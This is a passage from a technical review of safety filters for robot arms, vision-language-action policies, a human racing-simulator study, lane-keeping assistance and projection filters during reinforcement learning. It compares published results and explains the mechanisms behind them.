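The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), brakes the arm along its planned path without ever moving it off that path. It adds up the joint movements in a chunk to get waypoints, then computes the fastest smooth trajectory through them that respects the arm's limits. On the real arm, the policy receives only images and joint angles, not speeds, so its observations are much the same whether the arm moves slowly or quickly.

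The safety check runs up to a thousand times a second and follows a scheme from *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The filter takes the next short piece of the trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre along the same path. It then computes every place the arm could occupy during that time and every place the person could reach, allowing for the person's maximum speed and acceleration, sensor delay and measurement error. If the two regions stay apart until the arm has stopped, the arm executes the next piece. Otherwise it brakes using the last manoeuvre that passed the check, so it never starts a movement without a verified way to stop.

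The required distance can be large. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then decelerates at 2 metres per second squared. It travels about 11 cm in the 0.35 seconds before it stops. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 56 cm in the same time, so the arm must start reacting when the two are at least 67 cm apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) describes how the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 uses these quantities to set a speed limit. The specification also has a looser rule that permits contact if the force is low enough. PACS can enforce either rule.

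### What the 68 per cent refers to

The PACS team first tested the filter in simulation, on three standard tasks called Lift, Can and Square, while a sphere moved around the table in fixed patterns. The results table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the arm completed the task.

| Controller | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, direct control of the gripper | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
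| PACS trajectories, braking switched off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| CBF filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| PACS, no contact while moving | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| PACS, light contact permitted | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

The paper's claim that PACS beats CBF filters "by up to 68 %" refers to the 68-percentage-point gap between their average success rates over the three tasks, 72% and 4%. PACS therefore succeeded 18 times as often. The comparison slightly favours PACS, because the CBF filter had to avoid all contact and this version of PACS did not. The version of PACS under the same no-contact rule leads by 65 points on average, ranging from 30 points on Square to 86 on Lift.

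The success rate was about 70 per cent with or without braking. Most of the drop relative to direct control came earlier, when the software converted gripper movements into joint movements. A version that planned one action at a time, rather than a whole chunk, did 28 points worse. The baseline was a single CBF design, so its tuning may account for part of the gap.

The team then used a real Franka arm. In the sorting task, the arm had to put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with PACS and 43 per cent with the CBF filter. The recorded paths support the proposed mechanism. The CBF filter often pushed the gripper out of the region that the demonstrations covered, and the policy struggled to get back.

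In two other tasks, the arm took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Averaged over all the real tests, the arm succeeded in 80 per cent of runs with PACS and 79 per cent without it. Without PACS, the arm broke the safety rule in every run, during 56 per cent of the time steps. Breaking the rule meant that a forbidden contact was possible, whether or not one happened.

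### A CBF filter that raised task success

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month after PACS, introduced AEGIS, a CBF filter for vision-language-action models that needs no retraining. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and images of the scene to identify the object most likely to get in the way. An object detector and depth cameras locate that object, and the software encloses it in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another. Among the actions that satisfy the CBF condition for the distance between the ellipsoids, the filter then executes the one nearest to the proposed action.

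Hu and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, SafeLIBERO, by adding household objects to 16 existing tasks. Each object stands either near the target or directly in the arm's way. Across 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent, and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent. The advertised gains of "over 50%" and "nearly 10%" are in percentage points.

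The average combines a rise in success of 9 to 23 points in three groups of tasks with a fall from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent in the group with the longest tasks. Hu and colleagues saw the same mechanism as the PACS team. Some arms avoided the obstacle but rose to heights that are rare in the training data, behaved erratically and never returned to the task.

### Whether the two results conflict

The PACS study's headline figure compares a CBF filter with braking, while the AEGIS study's compares one with no filter. That difference doesn't explain why the CBF filter did far worse than the unfiltered arm in the PACS simulations, while AEGIS did better.

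| | PACS study | AEGIS study |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | moving sphere or human hand | household object standing still |
| Policy | mainly diffusion policies for single tasks | π0.5 |
| Filter compared with CBF | braking on the path | none |
| Success after breaking the safety rule | counts in the plain success rate | counts |
| Success without any filter | 70 or 91% simulated, 77% sorting | 57.8% |
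| Success with a CBF filter | 4% simulated, 43% sorting | 67.5% |

Much of the difference comes from how a collision affects the task. In SafeLIBERO, a carton that the arm knocks over may hide or block the object it has to fetch. AEGIS saved more episodes by preventing such collisions than it lost through distribution shift. In the PACS tests, passing too close to a hand did not stop the arm from sorting blocks, so the filter had few task failures to prevent and its corrections could do little except reduce success.

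Other researchers have also found that AEGIS raises success on SafeLIBERO. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran it with stricter collision detection and found that it raised success from 49.1 to 68.1 per cent. In Agarwal's rerun, success rose from 60.0 to 64.9 per cent.

The results on a real arm look quite different. *Intervention-Robust VLA* reports tests of a filter built like AEGIS. The two tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and closing a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task. The table gives the percentage of successful runs out of 20.

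| Demonstrations and filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths, no filter | 30 | 45 | 35 | 70 |
| Direct paths, filter | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Varied paths, filter | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
| Paths around obstacles, filter | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter and in none with it. But with the filter, π0.5 completed only one run in 20 after training on direct paths. GR00T's completion rate fell much less, and on the sponge task it didn't fall at all. The last two rows show results after replacing 150 of the 200 demonstrations with more varied ones. The filter and the number of demonstrations stay the same, so the large improvement must come from what the policy has learned to do when it is off the direct path.

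The breadth of the demonstrations is therefore the best available explanation for why the studies got different results. A CBF filter can help a policy that has learned several ways to finish a task, but severely degrade one that has learned only one way. The two main results are compatible, but neither predicts how a filter will affect another policy.

People could vary the demonstrations without an obstacle, by curving the path or shifting it to one side. Demonstrations of a different task also helped. When half of the training data for the drawer task consisted of detours with the sponge, success on the drawer task rose from 5 to 65 per cent. But the filter was still necessary. Without it, policies trained on varied paths or detours avoided collisions in only 65 to 80 per cent of runs with familiar obstacles, and in 35 to 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones.

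### Forearms, held objects and moving hazards

AEGIS protects only the gripper. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the rest of the arm may still hit things, and Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, report occasional elbow and upper-arm collisions when using a similar filter. This is partly because the policy commands the gripper's position, while separate software computes the joint movements to get it there. A filter that corrects only the gripper's command cannot fully determine where the elbow goes.

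Agarwal adds ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm and predicts their motion from the gripper's command. Wilkinson and colleagues instead filter the joint velocities, and their filter covers the whole arm and anything it holds. The table gives their results on SafeLIBERO in per cent. The last column gives the percentage of episodes in which the arm avoided every collision but did not finish the task.

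| Study and protected parts | Collision-free | Success | Both | Collision-free but failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal: none | 16.6 | 60.0 | 15.1 | 1.5 |
| Gripper | 68.7 | 65.6 | 51.6 | 17.1 |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 74.8 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 21.9 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: none | 23.1 | 49.1 | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| Gripper (AEGIS) | 73.0 | 68.1 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Whole arm | 76.7 | 52.2 | 38.0 | 38.7 |
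| Whole arm and held object | 91.2 | 55.5 | 52.1 | 39.1 |

In both studies, the widest protection prevents more collisions than protecting the gripper alone, but it hardly changes the share of episodes that are both safe and successful, because many episodes that would have ended in collisions become safe failures. Agarwal's comparison better isolates the effect of wider protection, because its last two rows differ only in which parts are protected. The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues also represents obstacles differently from AEGIS, which may explain some of its lower success. Wilkinson and colleagues describe arms that kept trying to pick up an object the filter prevented them from touching, and others that needed a long detour while the policy kept proposing the direct route.

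Most tasks require the arm to touch a particular object, so a filter must identify that object and leave it out of its constraints. Park and colleagues identify it from π0.5's own attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the network's output. One set of these weights reliably concentrates on the object the arm is approaching. The filter exempts that object and treats everything else as an obstacle. This gives the filter a little information about the purpose of an action, which plain projection lacks.

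The original AEGIS locates the obstacle only once, at the start, so if the obstacle moves, the filter steers the arm away from the obstacle's old position. When Park and colleagues tested this design with moving obstacles, it lowered success on the longest tasks from 63.5 to 44.5 per cent and reduced collisions only from 82.0 to 80.5 per cent. Their filter, which updates the obstacle positions at every step, cut collisions to 34.0 per cent, with a success rate of 45.5 per cent. If no permitted action exists, it stops the arm, whereas Agarwal's filter executes the original, possibly unsafe action.

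### Filters that learn what a failure looks like

Engineers can express a collision as a distance, but spilling is much harder to define. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, therefore train a filter to recognise it. They start with a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A classifier gives each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. The filter has to act earlier than that, so it uses the value

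V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max V(z′)),

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all available actions. Like other least-restrictive filters, this one switches to the safest action it has learned when a proposal would bring V close to zero, the point at which failure becomes unavoidable. Some later latent filters correct the proposal smoothly instead.

The team tested the filter on a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. They deliberately trained one diffusion policy to lift the bag by its closed end, and it frequently spilled about 85 per cent of the sweets. When sweets spilled with the filter on, the arm lost less than 5 per cent of them in all but one run. A second policy, which had learned a good grip, spilled one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter.

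In a simulated task, the arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, which an ordinary collision filter would forbid. The latent filter raised the share of runs that succeeded safely from 64 to 80 per cent and left no run unfinished. Another filter, with a strict threshold, left 70 per cent unfinished. The policy had learned by trial and error instead of from demonstrations, which may have prepared it better for corrections.

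These filters rely on the world model's predictions, which can also become unreliable under distribution shift. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a model that, once outside its training data, predicted that a robot would jump from a dangerous region to a safe one, which leads the filter to underestimate the danger. The compressed state may also lack information needed to judge safety, a problem that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the cameras then record and assuming the worst state within the observed margin of error.

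Most studies report only a filter's net effect, but *Back on Track* (2026) also counts the successes lost to filtering. Its filter uses a world model to plan a different course when the policy seems likely to fail. The filter saved 369 attempts that would have failed, but caused 102 to fail that would have succeeded. On a task with a thin wine bottle, the world model predicted grasps that did not happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over.

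### When stopping does not help

Braking on the path works if the hazard goes away. If a stationary carton blocks the path, the arm stops and never resumes, much like the stalled robots in the previous section. The PACS team designed the filter for moving hazards and left stationary ones to future work.

A stopped arm also cannot move out of the way. *Real-Time Sampling-Based Safe Motion Planning for Robotic Manipulators in Dynamic Environments* (2025) permits a collision once the robot has come to rest, and notes that this agrees with a stop category in the industrial robot standard ISO 10218. The rule is reasonable when a person brushes against a motionless arm, but much less so when the person stumbles towards a knife in the gripper or another machine is about to hit the arm. The arm then has to move away, even if it ends up in a position the policy was not trained on. Wilkinson and colleagues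 tested a filter that moves the arm away from obstacles. A person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace, and the arm still completed its task twice. They add that avoiding a fast enough obstacle would require the arm to exceed its speed limit.

Stopping can come too late or be dangerous itself. Once an arm has jerked the bag of sweets upwards, slowing down no longer prevents the spill. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over, so *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the robot's safe state as standing still and balanced.

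One alternative is to return the arm to familiar states. *TAIL-Safe* includes a recovery filter that guides the policy towards states from which the training data suggest it can succeed, and *SafeLoop* (2026) combines hazard forecasts with a rollback of the arm's movement. Another is to have the robot slow down on its path first and leave the path only if slowing cannot keep the person safe enough, as in *Safety in human-multi robot collaborative scenarios* (2021). A learned policy under this rule would face unfamiliar states less often, but it would still need varied demonstrations for when it has to leave the path.

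## Racing drivers whose steering and braking are corrected

Human drivers can say whether a correction spoiled what they were trying to do, whereas the researchers in the previous section had to infer this from a robot arm's failed runs. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute in which 83 people drove a racing simulator, most of them with software correcting their steering, throttle and brakes. Drivers felt more in control when the software adjusted their input than when it took over from them. The researchers did not measure whether either kind of correction let drivers carry out a plan, such as overtaking the car ahead.

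### One measure of danger, two kinds of correction

The simulator, Assetto Corsa, does not reveal the equations that move its cars, so the team trained a neural network to estimate danger from experience. The starting point is a margin g(x), the distance from the car to the edge of the track or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller. It is negative once the car has left the track or hit something. The network then estimates

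Q(x, u) = min(g(x), max Q(x′, u′)),

where x′ is the state that follows action u and the maximum is over the next action u′. Q is therefore the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it takes action u and then drives as safely as possible. The largest Q available in a state is the state's value, V(x). A second network, the fallback policy, learns to pick the action with that largest Q. Training took more than three weeks, largely because the simulator runs in real time. A network learns little about danger from a parked car, so the team had software drive the car into trouble first, for example by keeping it at full throttle when it should have been braking.

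Both filters in the experiment use these same two networks. The *last-resort filter* is a least-restrictive one, so it executes the fallback action once V reaches zero, regardless of what the driver is doing. The other is the "human-centered safety filter", or *minimal filter* for short. It looks for the action closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x), with γ = 0.7.

The check runs 30 times a second, and each time it allows V to shrink by at most 30 per cent.

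Suppose, as an invented example, that V is 20 cm as the car nears a corner and the driver's throttle input would cut it to 12 cm. The condition requires 14 cm, and the fallback action would keep V at 20 cm. If Q changes evenly between the two actions, the minimal filter moves the driver's input a quarter of the way towards the fallback, while the last-resort filter does nothing yet. If V falls at a steady rate, the minimal filter starts to act about a ninth of a second before the last-resort filter. When V reaches zero, only the safest action satisfies the condition, so both filters do the same thing.

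The filters therefore differ both in when they start intervening and in how far they move the driver's input, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Setting γ to zero would come close to separating them, because the minimal filter would then intervene only when the driver's next action was about to make failure unavoidable. Oh and colleagues tested ten values of γ from 0 to 0.9, but with an automated driver. Higher values gave a smoother ride and changed the driver's input more. The researchers chose 0.7 after trying the simulator themselves.

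The minimal filter is also not quite a projection, because it considers only actions on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback action. The software tests 2,000 of these and executes the permitted one nearest to the driver's. Searching among all possible actions was less safe in practice, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in the learned Q. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that blending a person's command with a robot's can cause a collision even if each is safe alone, just as averaging two demonstrated paths around a cup can. The racing filter avoids this by checking each blend against Q.

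### What the drivers did and felt

The participants were unpaid volunteers from the university, and most had driven a car but never raced. The team divided them into three groups of similar experience: 29 with the minimal filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with a slower Mazda on the track to tempt them into overtaking. When a driver crashed or left the track, the simulator put the car back at a standstill.

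Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes under their group's condition, then for another five minutes without help. Before the middle session, they learned only that they might receive AI assistance. After each session, they rated pairs of opposed statements on a five-point scale. The two statements about control were "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted".

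The table summarises the middle session. "Clear" means statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Measure | Minimal filter against last-resort filter | Minimal filter against no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the track | less often, not clear | less often, clear |
| Collisions | fewer, not clear | fewer, not clear |
| Confidence in driving safely | higher, not clear | higher, clear |
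| Feeling of control | stronger, clear | weaker, not clear |
| Feeling of smoothness | stronger, clear | weaker, not clear |
| Satisfaction | higher, clear | higher, clear |
| Lap time | shorter, not clear | shorter, not clear |

The minimal filter kept failures close to zero, but its effect on collisions is harder to judge. The team trained the networks against ordinary opponents rather than ones trying to cause a crash, because a filter that guarded against deliberate side-swipes would make overtaking impossible. Many drivers also passed the Mazda at odd places and then ran off the track because they were going too fast, so some risky passes ended as excursions instead of collisions.

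Oh and colleagues conclude that the minimal filter improves the feeling of control "without compromising robustness", and that drivers feel no less in control with it than when driving unaided. Both conclusions rest partly on differences that were not statistically significant. With fewer than 30 people in a group, the study could easily miss a modest drop in the feeling of control, and the unaided drivers did report the strongest feeling of control. The evidence for equal safety is somewhat better, since the minimal filter had a lower failure rate than the other filter.

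The drivers with no filter also rated the AI assistant, although they didn't have one, and their ratings give a baseline for the effect of merely expecting help. The minimal filter scored clearly above this baseline on trust and competence, but the last-resort filter did not. Drivers rated the last-resort filter as less predictable than the imaginary assistant, but their answers to the two statements about predictability agreed so poorly that this rating is unreliable.

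### Input modification as a measure of control

Besides asking the drivers, the team calculated *input modification*, the straight-line distance between the driver's input and the executed one, with steering, throttle and brake each scaled from −1 to 1. The minimal filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3 per cent of the driving time compared with 19.7 per cent, but its average input modification was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305.

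The meaning of these averages depends on whether they include the time without interventions. The paper's charts of input modification do include it. If the averages do too, a typical intervention moved the input by about 0.61 under the minimal filter and 1.55 under the last-resort filter. If they cover only the interventions, the total amount of correction over a session was nearly the same for both filters, and the minimal filter spread it over more time.

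On either reading, the measure favours the minimal filter by design. At each step, that filter picks the candidate closest to the driver's input, and input modification is that same distance. The result was not entirely certain in advance, because a filter that acts more often could have changed more in total. But it is weak evidence about people, so most of the support for the argument has to come from the questionnaires.

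The results support the main claim. The drivers felt clearly more in control with the minimal filter than with the last-resort filter. With the last-resort filter, their feeling of control fell from the first session to the second. The drivers did not know how the filters worked, and the formula does not guarantee that a smaller change feels like more control.

People may not dislike every switch between human and automatic control. In *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), users steered a simulated telepresence robot either by sharing control continuously or by pressing a button to take over, and the outcomes were similar. Those users decided when control changed hands, whereas the last-resort filter took control from racing drivers at the worst moment, without their asking.

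### Whether a driver can still overtake

A driver can feel in control even when the car is not carrying out their plan. The statement that the car "wasn't doing what I wanted" comes closest to measuring whether the car followed the plan, but the published score averages it with the other statement about control. A driver might also agree with it after a skid unrelated to the filter.

Suppose a driver pulls left to pass the Mazda before a corner and brakes too late. The safest action might be to brake hard and steer right, back behind the Mazda. The minimal filter's candidates all lie between the driver's input and that action, so any candidate that adds braking also reduces the leftward steering. Braking alone might have kept the car safe and on its passing line, but it isn't among the candidates. In that case, the driver loses the pass because of how the filter chooses among safe actions,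 and the correction distorts the driver's intent. Losing the pass would not count as distortion if every safe action required dropping back.

The study does not show how often either happened, because it reports no count of attempted or completed passes. Oh and colleagues deliberately gave the filter no model of what the driver intends, because earlier systems that relied on knowing the operator's habits worked poorly for a mixed group of people. Higher satisfaction is some evidence that races went as drivers hoped, but drivers could also have been more satisfied because they crashed less, even if the filter did not help them overtake.

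Lap times are a rough measure of whether the filters helped with the race itself. Only the group with the minimal filter averaged under three minutes in the middle session, though the differences between groups were not significant. The filter is not designed to make the car faster, so any time it saves may come from preventing failures, each of which returns the car to a standstill.

In the final session, without assistance, the drivers who had never had a filter kept getting faster. The other two groups slowed down and were slightly slower than the unaided group. Oh and colleagues read this as a hint that drivers had relied too much on the filter, letting it handle the difficult corners and learning less themselves. Slowing down is not enough to show that, because drivers who lose a filter also lose the time it saved them. Comparing them with the unaided group in the final session is more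 informative, but the difference was not significant. Ten minutes is also a short time to become dependent on a filter.

Oh and colleagues suggest countering over-reliance with cues that coach the driver before the filter has to act. The driver would still make the correction, and the cues could help with speed as well as safety.

### Showing people how the software corrected them

Whenever either filter acted, a horizontal arrow on the screen showed any change to the steering, and a vertical arrow showed any change to the throttle or brakes. Each arrow's length was proportional to the change. The team left out sounds, which might have distracted drivers at high speed.

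The arrows followed the same rule for both filters, so they don't explain why drivers preferred one filter over the other. But no group drove with a filter but no arrows, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arrows helped. Oh and colleagues warn that such cues may themselves change how people drive.

An earlier experiment with drones did make this comparison. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid (2021), in *Haptic Feedback Improves Human-Robot Agreement and User Satisfaction in Shared-Autonomy Teleoperation*, had twelve people fly a simulated drone on a search-and-rescue task. A control barrier function filter computed the safe command closest to the pilot's. In one condition the drone executed the safe command. In another it did the same, but the pilot also felt a force on the controls proportional to the difference between the safe command and their own. The force improved pilots' performance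 and satisfaction, and could bring pilot and drone into closer agreement. The sample was small, but the result suggests that part of the harm from a correction comes from not knowing about it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the pilot feels the force but the drone follows the pilot's commands. This preserves the pilot's plan but gives up the safety guarantee. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) builds on this version. After a flight, the pilot watches a replay and marks the force they would have wanted at a few moments. The software fills in the forces between those moments and adjusts two weights in the barrier condition, one for the distance to an obstacle and one for the speed of approach. A pilot might want an early, firm push near pedestrians and a gentle one near a wall. The warnings then reflect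 the pilot's preferences, but the software still has no information about where the pilot wants to go.

A display can also show what the machine is aiming for instead of what it has just changed. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), conveying the robot's intent to the operator improved understanding and agreement between them. Seven users preferred guidance through a force-feedback controller, and five preferred it through a joystick.

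### Cars that bounce between lane markings

Oh and colleagues asked drivers about their confidence as well as counting failures. They explain why with the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers a car back when it drifts towards the edge of its lane. They note that some drivers turn it off because the car bounces from one marking to the other, even though the system prevents lane departures. The truck study they cite for this does not describe bouncing, but car owners do in Consumer Reports' *Human Factors of Driving Automation* (2022). A Chrysler owner complains that the system sends the car between the markers "like a ping pong ball", and a Jeep owner keeps it off because of "the wheel fighting me for control".

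In *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, Deylen, Terrell and colleagues analysed 655 tests of 28 vehicles for the safety bodies ANCAP and Euro NCAP. Some of the vehicles zigzagged because they turned away from the line and then did little or nothing to straighten up. The remaining steering angle carried them towards the opposite line, often faster than the system could handle. A car 1.8 metres wide has 1.7 metres to spare in a 3.5-metre lane, so at a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second it crosses from one line to the other in under three seconds. Each correction keeps the car behind the nearest line, but neither the driver nor the manufacturer wanted the zigzag.

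Better systems steer the car back gently and straighten it, or first keep it from leaving the lane and then guide it along the lane. Consumer Reports found that an updated Hyundai system scored 12 points higher than the original, mainly because it held the car near the centre instead of letting it drift from side to side.

However, constant guidance can conflict with the driver's choice of position. Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Haptic Lane-Keeping Assistance for Truck Driving*, had 15 truck drivers try three systems on a test track. The first applied a fixed turning force to the wheel when it predicted the truck would be more than 0.4 metres from the centre. The second switched on at the same point but kept guiding the truck until it was within 0.15 metres of the centre. The third always guided the truck towards the centre. The table gives lane departures per stretch of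 track while drivers did a distracting task on a tablet, and satisfaction on a scale from −2 to 2.

| System | Departures | Satisfaction | Drivers who disliked its position in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | – | – |
| Fixed force beyond 0.4 m | 0.33 | −0.13 | 4 |
| Guidance back to 0.15 m | 0.33 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Continuous guidance | 0.38 | 0.45 | 7 |

All three systems prevented departures about equally well. Drivers were most satisfied with continuous guidance, but they also complained most about where it positioned the truck. On average, drivers kept about 20 cm to the right of centre, and the systems pulled them away from that position. Evidently, a correction can feel good without respecting the driver's choice, so the racing drivers' feeling of control cannot settle the question about overtaking.

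Drivers sometimes mean to cross a lane marking. Which?'s *Car safety tech driving motorists round the bend* describes a 75-year-old woman whose car turned the wheel as she steered around parked vehicles. A system that is easy to override would help her. Smoother steering would not solve her problem, because the lane marking is the wrong boundary when she is passing parked vehicles. Deylen and colleagues found that some of the vehicles that drew complaints took more than 3.5 newton metres of turning force to override, which is the most that ANCAP accepts.

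In Which?'s survey of 1,561 British car owners in January 2025, 42 per cent said they turned lane-keeping off at least some of the time, half of them because they found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. Turning it off can lead to avoidable deaths. According to figures that Deylen and colleagues cite, unintended lane departures account for 55 per cent of road deaths in Australia, and fitting lane-keeping systems widely could cut deaths in light vehicles by about 12 per cent.

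American data are more encouraging. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87 per cent of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought in for service around Washington, up from 51 per cent eight years earlier. The steering function was on in 76 per cent, and 11 per cent had only warnings on. Less annoying alerts explain part of the rise. But many newer cars also put the off switch in a settings menu instead of on a button, so some drivers may leave the system on because turning it off is a nuisance. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that Euro NCAP is developing road tests to measure directly how annoying the systems are, by comparing drivers' impressions of a steering correction with the forces the car applies.

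## Agents trained with the projection in place

A reinforcement learning agent can practise with a filter from its first action, often for hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas the racing drivers in the previous section had ten minutes to get used to theirs. The agent can learn to propose actions that still work well after correction, which can remove much of the distortion described so far. But projection also hides how far each unsafe proposal was from being safe, and without that information the agent may learn slowly or not at all.

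### The actor, the critic and a filter added after training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. Many methods train two neural networks at once. The *actor* is the policy, which proposes an action. The *critic* estimates Q(x, u), the expected return if the agent takes action u in state x and then follows the actor. (Here Q stands for reward, whereas in the racing filter it stood for a safety margin.) The training algorithm adjusts the actor using the slope, or gradient, of the critic's estimate. If the estimate rises when an action gets slightly larger, the algorithm adjusts the actor to propose a larger action.

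The simplest way to combine such an agent with a projection is to train it without the projection and add the projection afterwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) explain that this can miss the best safe action in Q-learning, which has no actor and picks the action with the highest Q-value. Projecting that action onto the safe set does not, in general, give the safe action with the highest Q-value.

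Suppose a robot has a left and a right wheel, and it should drive straight ahead at speed 2. Its score is

−(left − 2)² − 4(right − left)²,

so it loses points for driving at the wrong speed and more for turning. The best action is (2, 2), with a score of 0. Now a constraint limits the left wheel to 1. The nearest safe action is (1, 2), which makes the robot veer left and scores −5. Running both wheels at 1 would have scored −1.

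Gros and colleagues propose dropping the projection and choosing the safe action with the best learned value (Q), rather than the one closest to the agent's original choice. The critic must be accurate throughout the safe set, and its training must assume that the agent will choose only safe actions in future.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how much return policies lose when a filter is added only after training. They trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted positions, so the filter had to act. The highest possible return was 250. Policies trained without a filter or any penalty for breaking constraints averaged 222.1 when flying without the filter and 200.2 with it. The best policies trained with the filter averaged 214.1. On a real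 drone, where the maximum was 375, training with the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1. Policies that trained without the filter but were penalized for each violation achieved most of that gain, averaging 311.7.

### Two places for the filter

Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. If it is part of the environment, the agent submits a proposal p and observes only the consequences. The training algorithm needs no changes, and the critic learns the value of each proposal, including the effect of any correction the filter makes.

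In the second arrangement, the projection becomes the last layer of the actor. The critic evaluates only executed actions e, and the algorithm works backwards through the projection to calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. The two arrangements adjust the proposal in different directions:

filter in the environment: ∇Q(x, p)

filter in the policy: J ∇Q(x, e)

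Here J is the *Jacobian* of the projection, a table of the rates at which each component of e changes with each component of p.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the highest achievable return is the same in both arrangements. For some algorithms, every training update is also the same. One is A2C, whose actor samples its proposals from a learned distribution and whose critic evaluates states rather than actions. The arrangements differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose actor learns a single proposal for each state directly from the critic's slope.

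### Many proposals, one executed action

An agent controls one speed, which must not exceed 1. Whether it proposes 1.2 or 4, the filter executes 1. Both proposals lead to the same next state and reward, an effect called action aliasing, so the agent can't learn from its experience that 1.2 was much closer to the limit than 4.

Aliasing does no harm if the highest permitted speed is best for the task, because both proposals already produce it. But if the best speed is 0.5, both proposals need to come down, and lowering a proposal from 4 doesn't change the reward until the proposal falls below 1.

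Markgraf and colleagues state the general rule for a convex safe set. Take an action e on the boundary of the set. The *normal cone* at e contains every direction n for which

n·(s − e) ≤ 0 for all safe actions s.

These directions point straight out of the set. Every unsafe proposal of the form e + ζn, where ζ is positive, projects to e. On a smooth part of the boundary, the cone is a single direction, so the aliased proposals form a line. At a corner, the cone is a wedge. For example, if an agent sets two speeds that must each be at most 1, every proposal that breaks both limits, such as (1.1, 1.1) or (2, 5), becomes (1, 1).

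Replacing an unsafe action with a fixed fallback can discard even more information than projecting it. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that when a filter switches to the fallback, the executed action no longer depends on the policy. All unsafe proposals in a given state then have the same result, whereas projection usually preserves the part of a proposal that runs along the boundary of the safe set.

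If the filter is part of the environment, aliasing makes part of the critic flat. A perfectly accurate critic gives 1.2 and 4 the same value because they have the same consequences, so its slope between them is zero and the actor gets no gradient there. A less accurate critic can be more useful here, because neural networks tend to smooth over the sharp edge between the sloping and flat parts of Q, which leaves some slope where the true slope is zero.

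If the filter is in the policy, the critic evaluates only safe actions and doesn't go flat, but the Jacobian loses the same information. For a single linear constraint with vector g, the projection formula gives

J = I − g gᵀ/(g·g),

where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by J removes the part of the critic's gradient that lies along g. For the two-wheeled robot at its limit, the actor still learns how to adjust the right wheel, but it learns nothing about the left. Mathematicians call such a matrix *rank-deficient*, because its output covers fewer dimensions than its input. At a corner where the constraints fix every component of the action, J is zero and the actor learns nothing at all.

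These zeros are correct, because changing the proposal from 4 to 3.9 has no effect on the return. Gros and colleagues derived the matrix for general constraints and showed that leaving it out of the training algorithm would bias the actor's updates. The actor can learn to lower its proposals only if the designers add some other incentive.

### How much aliasing hurts

Markgraf and colleagues first illustrated the problem in one fixed state of a simulated quadrotor, where the best action was safe. They adjusted a proposed action 50 times by following a trained critic. Without a filter, the proposal reached the best action. With the filter in the environment, the proposal never entered the safe set, and the executed action was not the best one. With the filter in the policy, the proposal improved only along the boundary of the safe set.

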